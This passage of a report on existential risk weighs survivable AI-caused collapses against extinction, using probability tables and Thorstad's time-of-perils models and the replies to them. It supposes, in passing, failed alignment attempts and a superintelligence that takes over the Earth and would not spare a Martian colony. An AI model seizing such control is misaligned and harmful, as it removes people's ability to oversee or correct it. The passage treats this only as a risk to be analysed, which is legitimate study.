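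MacAskill adds that survivors might inherit dangerous technologies without the habits that made them safer. Nobody has estimated how much losing those habits, or keeping some institutions, knowledge and resources, would change the risk of a second catastrophe. If survivors didn't know why the first attempt had failed, and had several rival governments, they would have little reason to expect the second to go better. A society that had good records and wasn't racing a rival could reasonably be more hopeful.

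### What a collapse would cost

Parfit asked people to compare a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, because after the first, humanity could recover and have a long future. If the risk of another AI catastrophe is high, that long future is less likely, and the first war is closer to being as bad as the second.

We can estimate this roughly by combining the two models. Suppose again that alignment is equally likely to be easy, with 5% of attempts failing, or hard, with 60% failing, and that 40% of failures are survivable in either case. Each attempt in the easy case then has a 95% chance of success, a 3% chance of terminal failure and a 2% chance of survivable collapse. In the hard case, the chances are 40%, 36% and 24%. The table shows the chance of eventual success.

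| | Recovery is 90% likely | Recovery is 30% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first attempt | 74% | 69% |
| Knowing what the collapse reveals, but without its damage | 55% | 47% |
| After the collapse, including the damage | 49% | 14% |

The middle row is for a hypothetical society that has learned how dangerous AI probably is without suffering a collapse. When recovery is 90% likely, most of the fall from 74% to 49% comes from learning how dangerous AI probably is, and only about five points come from the harm the collapse has done to humanity's long-term chances. When recovery is 30% likely, that harm accounts for most of the fall.

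If someone prevented the collapse by luck, say by cutting off the AI an hour earlier, civilization would survive, but alignment would be no easier and probably still hard. People would then be trying to build advanced AI with their industry intact, and they might be overconfident because nothing terrible had happened.

Learning from the collapse would help most where recovery was likely, because knowing why the old AI failed is of limited use to people who never recover enough to make chips. If survivors halved the risk of every later attempt, their chance of eventual success would rise from 49% to 72% with a 90% chance of recovery, but only from 14% to 22% with a 30% chance.

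All these figures are for success of any kind, but some successes are much better than others. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue against the idea that nearly every future is either close to the best possible or close to worthless. They argue that values, institutions and the distribution of power can become locked in, with large and lasting effects on how good the future is. A rebuilt society could succeed at alignment and still lock in bad values, as Denkenberger fears. If success after a collapse were worth 80% as much on average as success without one, the 49% chance would be worth about as much as a 39% chance of success without a collapse.

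A collapse could also lead to a better society if it broke up a bad government before that government had an AI to keep it in power. In his essay, MacAskill suspects that a setback's effect on the quality of the future could matter at least as much as its effect on survival, but he isn't sure whether it would make the future better or worse.

### Would success end the danger?

So far, this report has used "success" to mean that humanity leaves the time of perils for good. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that humanity will. If the danger stays high whatever people do, a second attempt leads to a much shorter future than MacAskill or Cooper hopes for.

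Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, begins with a model in which every century is worth the same amount *v* and has the same existential risk *c*. The expected value of the future is then

*v* × (1 − *c*) ÷ *c*

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1%. In this model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%, because a higher risk also means there is less of a future to save. A high risk is therefore not in itself a reason to spend more on reducing it, though people who think existential risk is high often treat it as one.

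The time of perils changes this result, because surviving a dangerous period can lead to a very long safe one. Thorstad assumes a risk of 20% a century during the time of perils and calculates the value of cutting that risk by a tenth in the first century. The table gives the values in centuries.

| Length of the time of perils | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
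| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's prose gives 160 centuries for a two-century time of perils followed by a risk of 0.1%, but the formula gives 16.)

The values are large only if the danger soon falls to a very low level. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving the weekend and should do a great deal to improve it. The second will almost certainly die within the year even if they survive the first day, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

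Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk too weak. One is that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad replies that even if all countries acted as one, a country with 5% of the world's people that now considers only its own population would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction, far less than the fall in risk would require. Another is that people will settle other planets. This would protect them from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts natural existential risk at one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six from all causes. A superintelligence that had taken over the Earth would be unlikely to leave a Martian colony alone.

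A third argument comes from economics. As people get richer, an extra car or holiday matters less to them, and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, risk therefore rises at first and later falls towards zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the time of perils but objects that the model makes consumption the source of danger, while most of the feared risk comes from new technology. The model also assumes that people spend the ideal amount on safety, which they rarely do for benefits that the whole world shares. If Aschenbrenner is right, a collapse would do further harm by making people poor again and sending them back through the period when risk rises with wealth.

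Defenders of the time of perils hypothesis have two main replies. One is that some dangers come from a step taken only once. In a comparison from an online discussion of Thorstad's work, a sailor must put up a sail once, with a 50% chance of falling overboard, and is otherwise safe. Nobody knows when the sailor will make the attempt. Under one simple assumption about the timing, the chance of falling overboard is about 17% in the next century but 0.01% in a century 10,000 years from now. The risk drops even if the sailor becomes no wiser, because by then the sailor will almost certainly have already made the attempt.

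Building the first superintelligence might be a step of this kind, and a collapse would only mean taking it again. Another participant in the discussion replied that nuclear weapons have remained dangerous since their invention. Unlike nuclear weapons, superintelligence could remove other dangers, if people aligned it and could trust whoever controlled it. Thorstad deliberately leaves this argument aside in his papers, although MacAskill's hopes for a safe future mostly depend on it.

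The other reply is that the time of perils need not be likely. Richard Yetter-Chappell argues in *Rule high stakes in, not out* that even a small, non-negligible chance of a vast future makes the expected stakes very high. Thorstad answers in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, that even a 1% probability needs supporting evidence. The optimistic version combines four strong claims, which are that risk is very high now, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and that it will then stay low for a million years or more. Yetter-Chappell responds that Thorstad's own confidence about what technology can't do needs just as much defence.

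A reader of Chappell's essay suggests that the risk would not have to fall so suddenly. It would be enough for it to shrink in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed. Suppose the risk is one in five in the first century, one in six in the second, one in seven in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is then

4 ÷ (*n* + 4)

The chance of surviving 100 centuries is then nearly 4%, whereas a constant 20% risk would leave almost no chance. The expected length of the future is in principle unlimited, but the first million centuries add only about 49 centuries to it. The stakes become enormous only if later centuries are worth much more than this one, for example because far more people are alive.

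Thorstad doesn't apply the model to survivable catastrophes, but it is simple to extend. Suppose a collapse ruins one century's worth of life and leaves a 10% chance that people never recover. If risk stays at 20% a century forever, the future is worth four centuries of life and the collapse destroys about 1.3 of them, roughly a third of what extinction would destroy. If risk is only 0.1%, the collapse destroys about 101 of 999 centuries, or a tenth. Most of the loss in the high-risk case is the ruined century itself, while nearly all of the loss in the low-risk case comes from the chance of never recovering. Someone who doubts that the danger will ever end therefore has more reason to judge a collapse by the deaths and hardship it causes than by its effect on the distant future.
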